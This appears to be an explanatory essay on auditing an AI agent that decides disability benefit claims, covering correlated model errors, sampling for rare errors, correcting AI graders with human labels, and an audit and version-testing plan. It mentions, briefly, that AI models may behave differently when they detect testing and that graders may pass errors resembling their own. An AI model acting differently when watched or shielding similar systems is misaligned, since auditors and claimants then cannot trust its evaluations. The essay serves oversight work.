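Using another company's model as a second opinion helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them.

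When an AI agent repeats an error, the agency can correct the faulty instruction, rerun past cases, and list every claimant whose result changes, including those who never appealed. After discovering a judge's misreading, by contrast, it has to find the affected files and pay someone to read them.

Decisional independence does not protect an AI agent from inspection. The law protects judges so that claimants get decisions free of official pressure, and an agent cannot be threatened with dismissal. Auditors may select cases by which version of the agent decided them, read its records, and test it on pending claims. But the danger of official pressure is greater with software. When SSA targeted 106 judges under the Bellmon Review, the judges complained and sued. An official who can edit an agent's instructions could lower the allowance rate by adding a sentence telling it to be sceptical about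 pain, and no judge would be there to object. The agency should therefore log every change, who made it, and how it affected the allowance rate on a fixed set of cases. Auditors outside the programme should be able to read the log.

### Finding rare errors

Suppose an agent makes one seriously wrong decision in every 1,000. SSA receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance, so an agent that decided all of them would make about 2,200 serious errors a year. A random sample of 3,000 decisions would contain three such errors on average, but would have about a 5 percent chance of containing none. If reviewers find three, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 0.03 to 0.29 percent, or 340 to 2,940 errors per million decisions.

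Reviewers' own mistakes matter more when errors are rare. If one decision in 1,000 contains a serious error and reviewers wrongly fault 1 percent of sound decisions, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 30 false findings and three true ones. A second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one found should therefore check every suspected serious error.

A targeted sample finds more errors to learn from than a random sample of the same size. Suppose a model flags 20,000 of a million decisions, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 serious errors. If reviewers check 1,500 of the flagged decisions and 1,500 of the others, they will find about 60 errors in the first group and probably none in the second. A random sample of 3,000 would find about three, which is much less useful for working out what the agent does wrong.

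The targeted sample does little to lower the upper limit on the total number of errors. Finding no errors in 1,500 unflagged decisions is consistent with an error rate of 0.2 percent in the unflagged group, which would mean almost 2,000 errors among its 980,000 decisions. The flagged group might contain roughly 1,000 more, for a total of about 3,000, which is no better than the limit from the simple random sample. Only reviewing more unflagged cases can lower this limit much.

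### AI graders and how to correct them

Because human reviewers can check so few cases, many developers use an AI grader, a language model that checks another system's work. In a benefit agency, the grader would receive the claimant's file, the decision and a written standard, and record whether the decision contains an error. It could check every decision the agent makes.

Graders tend to give higher marks to longer answers, and they may also favour systems like themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A grader that shares an agent's misreading of the pain rule will pass the decisions that the misreading made wrong.

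Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's average without trying to make the grader better. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, a small set of cases with human labels measures the grader's systematic error, and the auditor then removes that error from the result for the large set:

corrected error rate = grader's rate over all cases + (human rate − grader's rate, both in the human-checked sample)

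Suppose the grader finds errors in 4 percent of 100,000 decisions by an agent. Human reviewers check a random 500 of those decisions without seeing the grader's marks.

| | Grader finds an error | Grader finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer finds an error | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Reviewer finds none | 4 | 466 | 470 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

The reviewers find errors in 6 percent of the sample and the grader finds them in 4 percent, so the auditor adds two points to the grader's overall rate of 4 percent and gets 6 percent. Without the correction, the auditor would report 4 percent with a margin of error of about 0.1 points by the usual formula, which would look very precise but be a third too low.

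*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is right on average and gives its variance. With the sample's own figures put in, the margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + (d − b²) ÷ m)

Here p is the grader's error rate over n cases, m is the number of those cases that people check, d is the share of the checked cases on which the grader and the reviewers disagree, and b is the difference between their error rates. In the example, d is 3.6 percent (18 of 500) and b is 2 points, so the margin is 1.7 points. The 500 human reviews alone would have a margin of 2.1 points. Without the grader, the agency would have needed about 290 more human reviews to reach the same precision.

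A poor grader does not reduce the number of human reviews needed. If the grader had found only ten of the 30 errors and raised ten false alarms, its estimate of the error rate would still have been 4 percent and the corrected estimate would still have been 6 percent. But the margin of error would have been slightly wider than with the human reviews alone. An agency should therefore calculate the margin with and without a grader before paying for one.

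The correction can also change which of two systems looks better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing feature improves an AI system's answers. The feature makes answers shorter, and the grader scores long answers higher, so its scores show no improvement. The student then marks 15 randomly chosen answers from each version without knowing which version wrote them. Correcting the grader's scores with these marks shows that the feature helps.

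A benefit agency could run into the same problem if a new version of its agent wrote longer denials, so it should calculate the correction separately for each version, and separately for allowances and denials. Fifteen cases would be far too few, because at an error rate of 6 percent they would contain about one error. Fifteen were enough for the student because each answer had a score out of 25, which carries more information than a yes or no.

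The method depends on a random sample of cases with good human labels, and in disability claims those labels are opinions. The correction aligns the grader with the reviewers, so it also reproduces any mistakes they share with the agent, such as overlooking a missing record.

It also corrects only the error rate. In the example, 6,000 of the 100,000 decisions contain errors by the reviewers' standard. The grader flags 4,000 decisions, about 3,200 of them correctly, so the agency knows roughly how many errors remain but cannot identify the other 2,800 or so claimants affected.

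Another problem arises when people label parts of a case but the agency wants a rate for whole cases. To handle this in search engines, where people judge individual documents but the score applies to the whole search, the ranking paper had to reformulate the standard correction. Veterans' claims have the same structure, since one claim can contain five medical issues. An agency's simplest solution is to have its reviewers judge every issue in each sampled claim, and to run the correction on whole claims.

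### An audit plan for one agent

Suppose an agent decides 100,000 disability claims a month, allowing 40,000 and denying 60,000. Before the agent starts, the agency has to define what counts as an error. SSA already has a usable definition of a good decision, which Ho and colleagues quote: "factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record, and policy compliant". A lawyer from outside the programme should also confirm that the policy is lawful, since Robodebt complied with its policy and was still unlawful.

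The agency then reviews 600 cases a month.

| Sample | Cases a month | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random allowances | 200 | Estimate the error rate among grants |
| Random denials, appealed or not | 200 | Estimate the error rate among refusals |
| Targeted cases | 200 | Find causes and correct individual errors |

The targeted cases would include those where the agent's repeated runs disagree, those the grader flags, and those that resemble decisions judges have overturned. Auditors should also look for doctors, lawyers or forms that recur across files, because an agent may accept a forged report as readily as a genuine one.

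Reviewers decide the random cases without seeing the agent's answer. When SSA built a model to predict which pending claims would succeed, it similarly kept the predictions from adjudicators to avoid influencing them. For 40 of the random cases each month, reviewers also look for evidence outside the file by writing to doctors, interviewing the claimant or paying for an examination. If the agency had refused the warehouse worker because a hospital record was missing, only this part of the audit would be likely to discover it.

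The plan would take about 1,520 hours a month, or nine full-time reviewers, if each of these 40 cases took ten hours and each of the other 560 took two. The random samples would contain 600 allowances and 600 denials in a quarter. If 3 percent of the allowances and 6 percent of the denials were wrong, the weighted error rate would be 4.8 percent, with a margin of about 1.3 points. The agency should also publish the error rate for each group.

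The agency also needs to decide in advance what result would stop the agent. If its limit for wrong denials is 5 percent, 17 or more errors in a month's 200 denials would put the whole Wilson interval above the limit. Staff would then take over denials until the agency had found and corrected the cause. Without such a rule, managers with a backlog will be tempted to wait for another month's figures.

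Because of Goodhart's law, the agency should leave the number of cases the agent closes out of its accuracy report, and the auditors' budget or bonuses should not depend on that number. The agency should also count separately the claimants who abandon their claims or never reply, and include some of their cases in its random sample.

If staff approve the agent's decisions, the audit should test the staff too. Auditors can insert a few files in which the recommendation is clearly wrong and count how many the staff correct before any letter goes out. Staff who approve 19 of 20 planted errors are not supervising the agent, even if the agency tells Congress that they are.

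AI models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so the main evidence should come from real decisions that auditors select after the agent has made them.

A new version of the model, or a change to its instructions, is in effect a new adjudicator, so earlier accuracy figures no longer apply. Before switching, the agency should run both versions on 2,000 past cases that it has not shown to the developers. Suppose the versions differ on 60 cases, with the new one denying 45 claims that the old one allowed and allowing 15 that the old one denied. The allowance rate would fall by 1.5 points, which is 1,500 fewer allowances a month for an agency that decides 100,000 claims a month.

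Reviewers need to decide only the 60 of the 2,000 test cases in which the two versions gave different answers, because both versions are equally right or wrong in the other 1,940. If reviewers prefer the new answer in 40 cases and the old one in 20, the new version is about one percentage point more accurate by their standard, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. They should look separately at the 45 cases that changed to denials, because all 20 cases in which they preferred the old answer could be wrongful denials. The agency should replace some of the 2,000 cases each year, since rules change and developers may gradually learn what the test contains.

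Agencies often buy models from companies that update them on their own schedule. The contract should therefore require notice of every change and let the agency keep the old version until it finishes comparing the old and new versions. The contract should also give auditors access to the agent's records. The auditors should report to someone outside the programme who can order the agent switched off.
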